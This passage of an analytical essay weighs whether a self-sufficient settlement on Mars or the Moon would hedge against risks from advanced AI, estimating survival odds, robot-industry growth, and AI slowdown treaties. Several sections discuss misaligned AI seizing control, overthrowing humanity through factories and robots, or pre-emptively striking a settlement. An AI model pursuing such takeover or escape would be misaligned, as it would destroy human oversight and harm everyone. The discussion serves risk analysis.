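Distance is much more useful against disease. An infected crew would probably fall ill during the months-long flight to Mars, and the settlers could refuse to let them in. *Security Among The Stars*, a summary of a 2022 essay that goes through the hazards one by one, concludes that settling other planets reduces some of them at once but leaves the risk from rogue AI unchanged.

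One commenter on the essay argues that isolation is harder to break in space than in a bunker. One tired resident could let an infection into a bunker by ordering food or leaving a vent open, and nobody might notice until it was too late. The commenter adds that a settlement might not need full independence to help. If a pandemic killed everyone on Earth, settlers who could outlast it and make a couple of trips home could repopulate the planet, so an outpost with several years of stores and a fuelled ship might be enough. The commenter thinks a colony could offer meaningful backup of this kind by 2050 to 2060, earlier than most of the plausible dates for a self-sufficient settlement.

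Thorstad thinks that people who could design a pathogen that killed everyone on Earth could probably also get it to Mars. They would certainly try if they wanted every human dead. They might infect a crew with something that caused no symptoms for a year, or contaminate a cargo of medicines. But nobody would be trying to reach Mars in an accidental release, or in an attack by people who cared only about enemies on Earth, so a settlement offers good protection in those cases. It offers some protection even against people trying to infect it, because they would have to get the pathogen past a quarantine.

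A nuclear war would be even less likely to reach Mars, since armies build their missiles to hit targets on Earth. It would also be less likely to kill everyone on Earth. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that human extinction is harder to cause than many people assume. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that he and his colleagues found that AI could in principle cause extinction, but that nuclear war was an unlikely way for it to happen and pandemics were a bigger threat. A settlement might survive almost any war on Earth, but people on Earth would usually survive too.

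AI could make such wars more likely. If a government believed that whoever built superintelligence first would permanently dominate everyone else, it might attack a rival's data centres before the rival succeeded. One proposed form of deterrence, mutual assured AI malfunction, relies on the threat of such sabotage. Kinsman, who co-founded a nuclear reactor company and so has a commercial interest in the idea, thinks the policy is unrealistic. He would rather spread data centres out, including to Mars, so that destroying them all becomes too expensive. He expects this to become the main incentive for settling other planets. If he is right, the settlement would host the machines being fought over, and the combatants would have a reason to build weapons that could reach it.

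### Dictatorship and gradual loss of control

A dictatorship could use AI to watch everyone and to replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse orders. Such a regime could become permanent without anyone dying. The question is then whether people on Mars could stay free and eventually build a large civilisation of their own.

Self-sufficiency would help a settlement resist a regime on Earth, which couldn't starve it into obedience by stopping deliveries. Messages take up to 22 minutes to reach Mars, so day-to-day control from Earth would be awkward, but AI systems loyal to the regime could enforce its rules inside the settlement without waiting for instructions. The regime could also send troops or robots, and the government or company that paid for the city might be part of the regime from the start. Whoever controls the air in a sealed habitat also has great power over the residents.

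Even if a settlement kept its freedom, the regime could use AI-directed industry on Earth to claim the asteroids and the other planets long before a million Martians could. Distance would give the settlers time and some hope of outlasting the regime, but their survival may preserve only a small part of what humanity could have become.

People could also lose control without a coup or an attack. Companies and governments may hand one decision after another to AI because rivals that use it do better, until people no longer direct the institutions that govern them. An expert quoted in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) expects that people could lose all their power either quickly, to a rogue AI, or gradually.

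Distance does little to protect a settlement from gradual loss of control to AI, since the same process can happen inside the settlement. With so few workers, settlers would have more reason than people on Earth to let machines make decisions. A small community might find it easier to agree on limits, and settlers could watch Earth's mistakes and learn from them, as Sagan hoped. But they would need to notice the problem while they could still manage without the machines, and settlers who rely on machines for air might never be able to.

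### Whether a settlement would add a danger

Forrest Landry argues that a colony on Mars would eventually lead to a war that destroyed one of the two planets. Remmelt (2023), in *Why a Mars colony would lead to a first strike situation*, presents the argument, which has four steps:

1. Slow communication causes the cultures of Earth and Mars to drift apart.
2. Their technologies drift apart as well.
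3. Eventually neither planet can tell what weapons the other has, but each knows that the other could destroy it without warning.
4. One of them attacks first to avoid being the victim.

Larks, a commenter, replied that messages between Britain and Australia once took months, yet Australians never wanted to attack Britain. Larks added that people could travel between Earth and Mars to study or work, and inspectors could look for weapons. Landry answered that technology makes cultures change much faster than they did in the age of sail, and that neither Britain nor Australia had weapons that could wipe out the other. Another commenter, Daniel_Eth, questioned each step of the argument. For example, one planet might have better technology and simply watch the other. And if superintelligence arrived before the colony was self-sufficient, there might be little technology left to discover, so the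 two planets would have nearly the same weapons.

On LessWrong, the replies to *Why a Mars colony would lead to a first strike situation* were mostly about tactics. One reader thought striking first would give no advantage, because defenders would see an attacking fleet days or months before it arrived. Another replied that a single ship could release thousands of nuclear weapons and decoys from far away, timed to arrive together, and that it could drop capsules of a deadly virus two days earlier so that people would carry the infection into their shelters.

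Others have reached both conclusions independently. *Colder Wars* argues that deterrence by threat of retaliation will fail in space and that pre-emptive strikes are almost certain. According to a review in Centauri Dreams, the political scientist Daniel Deudney opposes colonising space because he thinks the risks outweigh the rewards. Émile Torres, drawing partly on Deudney, concludes in Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* that spreading out could raise the chance of annihilation. The earlier Nautilus article is more optimistic, arguing that every side would lose more than it gained from a war in space, partly because settlements are too fragile to start one and partly because an enemy could aim meteors at Earth.

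Landry hasn't shown that war is inevitable. Each of the argument's four steps is possible, but the conclusion requires all of them to be nearly certain. The argument is also less relevant to AI because Landry expects the differences to become dangerous over hundreds or thousands of years. A settlement of a few thousand people in the 2070s could not threaten Earth in this way.

A weaker version of the argument matters for AI, and it counts against Rendall. An AI that had taken over Earth might not know what the settlers were building or whether they were training a rival AI, and cutting off contact would increase its uncertainty. If uncertainty about a distant neighbour's weapons is a reason to strike first, the AI would have a motive to attack even a settlement that kept to itself.

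### How much of the risk a settlement covers

Distance from Earth gives a settlement real protection against pandemics and wars, partial protection against dictatorship, and very little against misaligned superintelligence. The settlement's value as a hedge therefore depends on how much of the total risk comes from each.

Ord's estimates suggest that a settlement would be only a small hedge against existential risk. *Critical Review of The Precipice* notes that he puts the total risk this century at roughly 17%, with misaligned AI accounting for about ten percentage points. A settlement would do almost nothing to reduce the AI risk, which is about three-fifths of the total.

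The split is more even in *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an entry in a 2023 essay competition. It puts the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at 11.7 per cent if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070, of which 5.7 points come from loss of control and 6.0 from everything else, including AI-assisted pandemics and nuclear war. These figures are rough because they start from Metaculus forecasts whose reasoning nobody can check, and most of the later steps are the authors' own guesses.

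The table below uses the same even split between loss of control and other failures. The finer divisions and the survival chances are illustrative assumptions based on the arguments about each failure. For dictatorship and gradual loss of control, survival means the settlement stays free and preserves most of humanity's potential.

| Failure | Does distance help? | Share of AI risk | Chance that the settlement survives | Share of AI risk removed |
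|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned superintelligence that seeks resources or wants people dead | Hardly at all, because it can send probes | 35% | 1% | 0.4% |
| Misaligned AI that kills people on Earth but has no use for Mars | Yes, until its plans change | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| Gradual loss of human control | Little, because settlers face the same pressures | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Pandemic made with AI's help | Yes, unless someone carries it there | 20% | 70% | 14% |
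| War fought with or over AI | Yes, unless the settlement is a target | 5% | 80% | 4% |
| Dictatorship held up by AI | Partly, because it gains time | 25% | 25% | 6.3% |
| Total | | 100% | | 28% |

With these numbers, a settlement that already exists removes about 28 per cent of the existential risk from AI. Nearly two-thirds of that reduction comes from pandemics and wars, which make up only a quarter of the risk. Someone who thinks, like Yudkowsky and Soares, that loss of control is the main danger might assign it 90 per cent of the risk. The settlement then removes about 12 per cent. Both figures must be multiplied by the chance that the settlement exists in time, which is about 3 per cent in the worked example. This gives a reduction in AI risk of about 0.8 per cent with the even split and 0.4 per cent with the more pessimistic one.

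## How AI could speed up settlement, and whether in time

The estimate of a 1 to 5 per cent chance that settlement comes first is based on people and ordinary machines building it. AI-directed robots might do in ten years what would otherwise take most of a century. A settlement is useful if it is self-sufficient when a catastrophe strikes, and years may pass between the arrival of transformative AI and any catastrophe it causes. If robots finished a settlement during those years, it would still be in time, even though transformative AI had come first.

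### Robots that build robots

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe how physical production could grow that fast. They wrote it for Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, and call it a rough note in which they have limited confidence. They divide the industrial explosion into three stages.

The speed-up begins with AI directing human labour. Workers might wear phones that let an AI watch and listen as they work and give them advice, while other systems reorganise whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar guess that better advice would make workers about twice as productive and that better management would make firms about three times as productive. The number of manual workers might also double as people who had lost office jobs to AI joined them. Together these gains would multiply physical output by roughly ten, but only once,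 because there is a limit to how fast people can work.

In the next stage, robots replace the people. A network of factories would make parts for one another's machines until the network could reproduce everything in it, though no single robot would copy itself. This is industrial closure on the scale of an economy. From then on, growth compounds, because every new robot can help build more.

The last stage is nanotechnology, in which extremely small machines build larger things. Small things, such as bacteria, can generally reproduce faster than large ones. This stage is the most speculative of the three, and a settlement could do without it.

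Davidson and Hadshar expect all this to start later than the corresponding explosion in AI software, because physical work is harder to automate. Office work leaves behind records that an AI can learn from, but companies have to pay to collect data on physical tasks. Physical tasks are also more varied than those in AI research.

They expect industrial growth to be slower as well. A company that has trained a powerful model can run millions of copies at once, but one that had designed a perfect humanoid robot would need years to manufacture millions. The underlying technologies also improve at different rates. The computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles in a year or less. Robots take perhaps one to four years to double.

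### How fast robots could multiply

The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double, with people doing most of the work. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how long a doubling would take if AI did all the thinking but physical technology stayed as it is.

One way to estimate how fast industry could grow is to compare what factories produce with what they are worth. In 2022, American manufacturers added value equal to about half the value of their buildings and equipment. If they had reinvested all of it in more of both, they could have doubled their stock in about two years. This estimate excludes wages and the time it takes to build a factory. But robots can work all night, and better management by AI might cut the time by a factor of two to four. With these adjustments, the doubling time is about a year, or a little less.

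The other method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and twice as well would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so if it cost $100,000 to make, it would cover its cost in five months. But today's price depends on spreading the cost of a factory over many years. If the number of robots doubled every year, the factory would have to pay for itself in one year. Building factories in weeks would also be far more expensive than taking the usual one or two years. Correcting for both raises the payback time to one to two years, and free AI labour lowers it to about a year.

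Davidson and Hadshar estimate a doubling time of about a year in the main part of the note, but their appendix ends with "a few years". The longer figure may be safer, because both methods rely on prices from an economy in which a robot maker can buy steel, motors and electricity from other firms. If every firm is doubling at once, mines and power stations have to double too, and the slowest of them limits everyone's growth. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge this limit but leave it out of their calculation. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, all in high demand, have doubled in number about every two years.

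A thousandfold expansion takes about ten doublings (2¹⁰ is 1,024). It would take about ten years at one doubling a year, thirty years at one doubling every three years, and 69 to 138 years at ordinary growth of 5 to 10 per cent a year.

Growth might also accelerate. If robots become twice as easy to make, their growth rate doubles. Based on how quickly costs have fallen in other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings of the robot population. If it doubles after every three, and the first doubling of the population takes a year, a thousandfold expansion takes about five and a half years. They use biology to estimate an upper limit on growth. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so they suggest that robot populations might eventually double in days or weeks.

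### A small seed on the Moon

All those figures are for Earth, where robots would start with eight billion people and a complete industry, whereas on the Moon they would have only what a rocket could land. In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016), four researchers at NASA's Kennedy Space Center modelled how little the robots could start with.

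Earlier designs for a self-copying factory came to about 100 tonnes. The NASA group's first shipment weighs only 7.7 tonnes and can't copy itself. It contains five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers, three humanoid robots and a power station. Together, the printers produce four kilograms of parts an hour. If they ran 70 per cent of the time, they would make about 49 tonnes in two years.

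The first lunar alloys would be poor, so the second generation of machines would have to be two and a half times as heavy as the first to do the same job. One set would weigh about 19 tonnes, and the printers could make roughly two and a half sets. Later generations would add better metals, plastics and chemicals, much as industry on Earth did between the eighteenth and twenty-first centuries, but with all the knowledge available from the start.

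Earth supplies the electronics at first. The third generation makes 90 per cent of its own, the fifth 99 per cent, including computer chips, and the sixth makes everything. Metzger and colleagues consider that last step economically necessary. If lunar industry kept importing chips, the mass imported would grow exponentially along with the industry, and within a few decades the chips would cost too much to launch, even though they are light.

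They ran the model at two speeds:

| | Slower version | Full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Mass landed from Earth | 12 tonnes | 41 tonnes |
| Industry after six generations | 156 tonnes | Up to 40,000 tonnes |
| Humanoid robots | 60 | Up to 100,000 |

The slower version takes about 20 years. At full speed, with two years between generations, the industry would grow from the 41 tonnes landed to its final 40,000 tonnes in a little over a decade. That is a nearly thousandfold increase, so the growth rate is close to Davidson and Hadshar's one doubling a year, although the two groups reached it in different ways. The final mass is also more than the 30,000 tonnes of equipment that Turyshev thinks 1,000 settlers would need. One Starship could land all 41 tonnes if it achieves the 100-tonne capacity that SpaceX hopes for.

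How fast the industry grows depends on assumptions about the machines. If the industry has solar power 40 per cent of the time instead of 70, it ends up less than a tenth as large. If the robots take three times as long to assemble things, either the landed mass rises to 83 tonnes or the schedule lengthens by six to eight years. The model assumes that printers make 0.5 kilograms an hour, but commercial printers made only 0.10 to 0.15 when the group wrote. At that speed each generation could take ten years, and six generations could take sixty. The group expects to avoid this delay by printing moulds and casting the parts in them.

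Metzger and colleagues call their assessment "very rough", and they leave out the cost of developing the machines and paying people on Earth to operate them. A related paper, *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016), estimates that a lunar outpost and the industrial hardware would cost less than 30 per cent of the civil space budgets of the countries that run the International Space Station. That is affordable, but few governments would give up that much of their space programmes for it.

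The model, which counts refineries and robots, also leaves out people and the bedrooms, farms and hospitals they would need. It relies on the Moon being close. A radio signal takes about two and a half seconds to get there and back, so an operator on Earth could work inside a simulated copy of the scene while the robot imitated each movement. Mars is too far away for this, so robots there would have to work without operators much earlier.

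### What AI would and would not shorten

AI would help a settlement most by supplying skills. An AI that knew every trade could direct as many robots as the settlers could build. The population would then only need to be large enough to have healthy descendants, perhaps several thousand people. The settlement could skip most of the growth from a thousand people to a million, which was the slowest part of the ordinary schedule.

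Faster growth would also make it easier to keep up with repairs. When a settlement grows by 5 per cent a year and its equipment wears out at the same rate, half of the equipment it makes goes to replacements. If it doubles every year with the same rate of wear, replacements take only about 5 per cent.

The last few per cent of industrial closure are less certain. In an afternoon, an AI could design a chip factory small enough for a town, or a plant that makes a hundred medicines in small batches, but someone would still have to build and test it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), another Forethought paper, argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years, but unevenly. Fields that advance by reasoning and simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, would speed up most, while those that depend on slow or expensive experiments,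 such as drug development, would lag.

AI cannot shorten the distance to Mars, and until the settlement can make a broken part itself, it may still have to wait two years for the next ship. However, a settlement that grows from a small set of starting equipment needs few landings, and robots that could improvise would need fewer replacements from Earth.

Testing many habitats at once could shorten some of the long tests. If robots built a hundred habitats, they could gather 430 failure-free habitat-years in a little over four years, enough to show that a habitat has an even chance of lasting a century. But copies of one design share its faults, and a four-year test would miss a seal fault that causes failure in the twentieth year.

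AI would not make children grow up faster. But robots could build large rotating habitats with full Earth weight and thick radiation shielding, where having children would be less risky than in Martian gravity. The settlement might then be able to renew its population decades before anyone had proved that it could.

The table below puts these steps together. The durations are assumptions, and time is counted from when AI matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The goal is a settlement of 10,000 people, which needs 300,000 tonnes of equipment at Turyshev's figure of 30 tonnes per person. A 30-tonne seed would reach that mass after about 13 doublings. In the fast version, doublings take a year each at first, and the doubling time halves after every three doublings. In the slow version, every doubling takes two years.

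| Step | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Robots learn to do a factory's physical work | 2 years | 5 years |
| The first equipment works on another world | 2 years | 5 years |
| Industry grows from 30 to 300,000 tonnes | 6 years | 27 years |
| People move in and live through a trial without deliveries | 3 years | 8 years |
| Total | 13 years | 45 years |

If AI reached that level in 2030, the settlement would be ready between 2043 and 2075. The 2043 date is about thirty years earlier than ordinary engineering could plausibly achieve. The 2075 date is no earlier than the best case for ordinary engineering, because a doubling time of two years and a few delays would be enough to cancel all the time AI saves.

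### Rockets and AI in one company

SpaceX is already trying to combine spaceflight and AI. In February 2026 it took over xAI, which makes the Grok models. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the June version of its prospectus, describes solar-powered satellites that would carry AI chips. SpaceX expects to launch the first in 2028 at the earliest. It argues that electricity supply on Earth can't keep up with AI, and that a solar panel in space produces more than five times as much energy as one of the same size on the ground.

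Plans for these satellites, called Starmind, have advanced quickly. In November the Federal Communications Commission, the American regulator, authorised up to a million of them, with the first to be in orbit by 2033 (Aviation Week, *FCC Greenlights SpaceX Plan For Orbital Data Centers*). Each would measure 70 to 75 metres (Szondy 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*). On 1 December the chipmaker Nvidia announced a computing platform it had designed with SpaceX for the satellites (Wall 2026, *The heart of Starmind*). Starship, the rocket meant to launch them, put its first working satellites into orbit only in September (Wall 2026, *Wow! Watch SpaceX's Starship megarocket deploy satellites into orbit for 1st time*), and those were for internet service.

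Musk told investors in August that SpaceX would build factories on the Moon, with mostly robotic workers, to make more satellites. He said it would happen "faster than you think" but gave no firm date, according to Scientific American's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*. Starship would carry the robots to the Moon, where they would assemble the satellites, according to Loupia (2026) in *Et maintenant, SpaceX veut construire des usines sur la Lune*. An electromagnetic launcher could then throw them into space without a rocket.

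NASA also plans to send equipment before residents. The Fortune article *Elon Musk wants to build AI satellite factories on the moon* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives the agency's schedule. Robots would survey the Moon's south pole, NASA would install power, cargo and communications systems between 2029 and 2032, and it would make the base fit for long stays only after that. Eight companies, including SpaceX, can compete for deliveries worth up to $10 billion.

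None of this hardware is working on the Moon yet. Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) quotes SpaceX's warning to investors that its orbital and lunar projects are at an early stage and "may not achieve commercial viability". The warning shouldn't count for much, because American law requires companies to list such risks. SpaceX's lack of any Moon landing so far matters more.

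Even if SpaceX's plan to make satellites on the Moon succeeded completely, it might not bring an independent city much closer. SpaceX would make the heavy parts of each satellite from lunar material and ship the chips from Earth. This makes business sense because chips are light and lunar chip factories would be hard to build, but Metzger and colleagues thought that making chips on the Moon was an essential step. Satellite production also needs few residents, so SpaceX could end up with an enormous robotic economy on the Moon and a few dozen people to look after it.

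The excavators, refineries and solar-cell machines would still be useful to settlers, who need most of the same heavy goods. But the satellites would add to the world's AI computing power, and the prospectus lists growth of about a terawatt a year as a purpose of going to the Moon. The United States uses electricity at an average rate of about half a terawatt. If the plan works, it will speed up both settlement and AI. It would also put a great deal of AI hardware in space before the settlers arrived, so distance would protect them less.

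### The gap between useful and dangerous AI

AI could build a settlement in time only if it became useful for building long before it became able to cause a catastrophe, but the two abilities overlap. To build an independent city, an AI would have to design chemical plants, direct thousands of robots for years with little supervision, and handle unforeseen problems. An AI that could do this could also make weapons, and it could run an economy without people, so it would no longer need to keep anyone alive to maintain its power stations.

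Davidson and Hadshar point out that a faster industrial explosion would, other things equal, let AI overthrow humanity sooner, because many routes to a takeover involve control of new factories and robots. Better robots therefore bring both the settlement and the danger sooner. If a misaligned AI waited until robots could replace human workers, it would get its chance at about the time robots started building the city.

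The order of events also makes it harder for settlement to come first. If software improves earlier and faster than robots, AI may be far beyond human ability by the time robots can build a factory on Mars. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates from early-2025 trends that once AI contributes as much research effort as people do, its contribution would keep growing at least 25-fold a year. It would be more than 600 times as large after two years, while even the fast construction schedule takes 13 years.

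The best reply comes from the lunar model by Metzger and colleagues, who rank robots by the animals they resemble. A lizard-level robot can recognise and handle objects, a mouse-level robot learns from success and failure, a monkey-level robot can foresee what others will do, and a human-level robot reasons abstractly. They calculate that industry on the Moon could become self-sufficient with robots no more advanced than mouse level, which could not overthrow a government. If people built the whole industry with such robots, under instructions from engineers on Earth, AI might become useful for settlement decades before it became dangerous.

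That might have happened if AI had developed in the order they expected, with mouse-level robots by 2030 and abstract reasoning by 2050. But abstract reasoning came early. AI models in 2026 can do programming tasks that take a professional hours, while factories still depend on people for manual work. Companies could run lunar robots on limited software, but they or others could still build more capable systems on Earth. The lunar robots would have to finish their work while those systems were still under control.

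Some dangers could arise before superintelligence. A settlement would protect best against engineered pandemics, and an AI that matched human experts in biology might help someone cause one. Such an AI could arrive years before robots were able to build a city, in which case the settlement would not exist when it was most useful.

### Three courses the transition could take

Let *B* be the number of years it takes to build the settlement and *G* the average number of years before the danger strikes, both counted from the arrival of AI that matches top experts. If the danger has the same chance of striking each year until it does, the chance that the settlement is ready first is e^(−*B*/*G*). The table uses the 13 and 45 years estimated above.

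| Average wait for the danger | Ready in time, fast construction | Ready in time, slow construction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.2% | Almost 0% |
| 10 years | 27% | 1% |
| 30 years | 65% | 22% |

Suppose first that AI stays capable but controllable for a generation (roughly the last row). People direct it, it does most of the world's work, and nobody yet knows how to make a much stronger system safe. A settlement built during this period is a hedge, because the danger from a stronger system is still ahead. Governments might try to prolong this period.

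However, other ways of protecting humanity would compete with settlement for the same robots. An economy that could build a city on Mars could also build deep shelters on Earth, stockpile vaccines for everyone, and filter the air in every public building. The controllable AI could also research how to align its successors. These measures would become cheaper at the same time as the city, and most would be ready sooner. Settlement would still add a different kind of protection, particularly against threats nobody had thought of.

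If AI rises quickly to superintelligence, the first row applies, and settlement is neither a hedge nor a result of success. When the danger arrives, there may be a crew and some half-built factories on the Moon, but the outpost will still depend on supplies. If the AI that takes over on Earth also directs the robots, it will take over the outpost intact. Cotra's naive extrapolation, which reached superintelligence within a year, and the AI Futures Project's November forecasts both point toward this case.

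In the remaining case, people build the settlement only after AI has proved safe. Construction could then be very fast, since an aligned superintelligence would be a better engineer than anyone alive, and the city might be larger and more comfortable than anything Musk has promised. The settlement would come too late to protect anyone from the AI transition, which would already have gone well, but it could still protect people from asteroids and any other remaining dangers.

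This last case is easy to confuse with the first, because both end with robots building a city on Mars. Someone who argues that AI will soon make settlement cheap, and that settlement will therefore protect humanity from AI, is assuming that the AI will behave well.

How much AI adds to the chance of a timely refuge depends on how likely AI is to stay controllable for a long time. If there is a one in five chance of a long controllable period, averaging 30 years, and the period otherwise lasts two years, the settlement is ready in time in about 4 to 13 per cent of cases, compared with roughly 3 per cent from ordinary engineering in the earlier worked example. The one in five is only a guess, and the result is nearly proportional to it. The result also doesn't account for whether the settlers, who would depend on AI-directed robots, would survive the danger.

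### The race for resources beyond Earth

Waiting for proof of safety is harder because an industry that multiplies itself gives a lasting advantage to whoever starts first. Metzger and colleagues imagine a mature space industry that triples in size every year. A country with a two-year lead would have nine times the industrial capacity of its rival, and as long as both grew at the same rate, it would keep that ratio until one of them ran out of resources in the solar system. They describe this as a significant risk to national security.

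Earth's limits would push the leaders to expand into space. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching Earth could power about a hundred trillion humanoid robots. Manufacturers had made fewer than a hundred thousand by 2025, but reaching a hundred trillion would take only about thirty doublings. After that, growth would have to continue in space. It would have to move there well before then if people objected to sharing the planet with so many robots.

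*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* therefore lists races to seize resources beyond Earth among the "grand challenges" that advanced AI would bring, along with new weapons and AI-supported autocracy. Such a race could shorten the period in which AI remains controllable, on which the hedge depends. A government that feared losing the asteroids permanently would have a strong reason to give its AI systems more freedom and skip tests. It might also settle Mars to secure a claim rather than to preserve the species, and such a settlement could become a target in the dispute.

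The paper recommends that governments start work early on a legal framework for property claims beyond Earth. According to the paper, they probably can't leave every such problem for a superintelligence to solve, because some agreements are possible only before one exists. Two governments that each think they might lose the race have a reason to agree to share what lies beyond Earth, but once one of them has nine times as many factories as the other, it has much less reason to agree.

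## What would happen if advanced AI were delayed

Governments could also let a settlement come first by delaying AI until one was ready. In September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies made new commitments as part of a proposed slowdown. Experts assess the proposal in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). The length of a slowdown matters most for settlement, and proposals range from about a decade to no fixed end.

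### A deal that lasts until 2040

The most detailed proposal is Plan A, a recommendation written as a scenario and published in July 2026 in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. In the scenario, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Co-author Thomas Larsen says in Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

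Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains how the deal would work in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Neither country trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if one side cheats. Only a few companies can design or make advanced AI chips, so the two governments can control where new ones go. Most existing chips are in giant data centres that are hard to hide, and sales records help trace the rest. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The chips would go into data centres that both sides inspect.

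Companies then train better AI under a capability limit that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop at about the level of the most brilliant humans and use those AIs, confined to guarded data centres, to work on alignment. Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* explains that companies must also publish their research, so that secret discoveries bring less advantage. If the deal collapses, governments can disable or destroy the large data centres before anyone uses them to race ahead. The AI Futures Project calls this "mutually assured compute destruction".

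Alexander gives several reasons for not waiting much longer. Treaties fail, as the START agreements on nuclear weapons did after a few decades and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran did after barely two years. A country that hid 1.5 per cent of its chips might build a dangerous AI in a little over a decade. Chips and algorithms also improve, so a project that now needs a city-sized data centre might eventually fit in a university laboratory, where inspectors would struggle to find it.

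### Bans with no end date

Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop the development of superintelligence, and *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* sets out how. Article I requires governments to prevent anyone under their jurisdiction from building superintelligence. Because nobody knows how close superintelligence is, governments must also stop work that would "materially advance" toward it. Article XII allows pre-emptive action against violators, including countries that never signed.

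The treaty has no time limit, but Bostrom (2026) observes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, perhaps with help from a team of genetically engineered geniuses. A researcher in this field, commenting on *AI 2040*, thinks genetic engineering of embryos is quite likely to work within a couple of decades. The children would need another twenty years or more to grow up, and then time to do the research, so a ban that stayed in place until they finished might last until about 2080.

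Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a similar agreement. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large training runs and dangerous research, but people could keep using today's safe AI.

The AI Futures Project also describes a shutdown, Plan S, which it thinks might be better than Plan A. In the same discussion, a contributor to the project favours either a shutdown of more than 25 years or tight limits on the supply of chips, which might delay AI by 15 to 30 years. Another commenter would destroy many existing chips, chip factories and the machines that equip them. If the agreement then failed, rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years, during which governments could negotiate a new one. This commenter would happily wait a century. Kokotajlo replied that talks on restarting AI might never finish, while a secret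 project with 100,000 chips slowly approached superintelligence.

### How long a delay settlement needs

The table assumes that superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, as in *AI 2040*, and that people build the settlement with ordinary engineering.

| Proposal | New date for superintelligence | Settlement by then, if work goes well |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 2040 | Outposts and pilot plants |
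| Tight limits on chips | 2045 to 2060 | Perhaps a dependent base for 1,000 people |
| Shutdown of more than 25 years | After 2055 | A growing base that still needs imports |
| Ban until engineered geniuses finish their work | About 2080 | Possibly self-sufficient |
| Ban for a century | About 2130 | Self-sufficient, if growth and births go well |

AI would have to be delayed by roughly 45 years to reach the mid-2070s, about the earliest plausible date for a settlement's independence, and by 90 years to reach 2120. Plan A provides a ten-year delay, and it may not delay transformative AI much at all by the definition used here. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, describe growth as roughly doubling every year during the slowdown. Machines would therefore transform the economy in the 2030s even though superintelligence was delayed.

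A ban also has to last all of those years. Suppose it begins in 2030 and has a 3 per cent chance of collapsing in any year, so that it lasts about 33 years on average, and that transformative AI follows immediately after a collapse. The ban then has a 25 per cent chance of lasting until 2075. Using the readiness figures from the earlier worked example (1 per cent before 2055, 10 per cent from then until 2085 and 40 per cent afterwards), settlement comes first in about 11 per cent of cases. If the annual chance of collapse is only 1 per cent, settlement comes first in about 25 per cent of cases. Destroying the chip factories as well, if they took 15 years to rebuild, would raise the 11 per cent figure to about 16 per cent.

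Even a durable ban on advanced AI would probably end before a settlement was ready, and governments are unlikely to agree to such a ban. If there is a one in ten chance of a ban with a 3 per cent annual risk of collapse, the overall chance that a settlement comes first rises from about 3 per cent to 4 per cent.

### The industry that a limit takes away

Robots directed by advanced AI might build a settlement in as little as 13 years. A strict ban would forbid that AI, so the settlers would have to rely on ordinary engineering, which would take much longer. They might also get less money from SpaceX's AI business.

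Destroying the chip industry might do even more damage. The commenter who proposed it expects little effect outside AI, but Kokotajlo imagines a world where people "have learned to live without computers". A space programme could manage with older chips, but it would still need chips of some kind.

Plan A keeps most of the industry. According to a footnote quoted in a comment on the project's blog, average real wealth grows about 200-fold during the 2030s. It would therefore double about every 16 months, close to the pace at which robots could build a settlement quickly. But governments would cap the number of new robots and auction permits for them, so anyone building a city on Mars would have to bid against factories on Earth.

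The main problem with Plan A for settlers is that its delay is too short. If AI matches top experts in 2035, the fast construction schedule finishes in 2048 and the slow one in 2080, both after superintelligence arrives. Alexander says there is much less need to hurry once people trust AI systems enough to give them the final say over nuclear weapons. He would let those systems take until 2100 to make superintelligence safe. With that much time, robots could finish a city decades before superintelligence existed. The city would still come after transformative AI, and it would be a hedge only against mistakes by systems people had already decided to trust.

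A rule that bans general AI but permits narrow industrial AI might give a settlement more time without depriving it of robots. Metzger and colleagues thought that robots with the intelligence of a mouse could run a self-sufficient industry on the Moon, with help from engineers on Earth. If such machines let a settlement of 1,000 people grow by 20 per cent a year instead of 10, it would reach 10,000 people about 12 years sooner and a million about 35 years sooner. They would not, however, shorten the wait to learn whether children born off Earth can have healthy children themselves.

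It is hard to decide which AI counts as narrow. A program that controls one furnace is easy to permit, but a system that can run a whole factory on Mars, diagnose unforeseen faults and redesign the parts is close to the general AI engineer that a ban is meant to prevent. A narrow-AI rule favours settling the Moon, because engineers on Earth can guide robots there but not on Mars. However, settlers on the Moon would find it harder than settlers on Mars to obtain nitrogen, and probably harder to have children.

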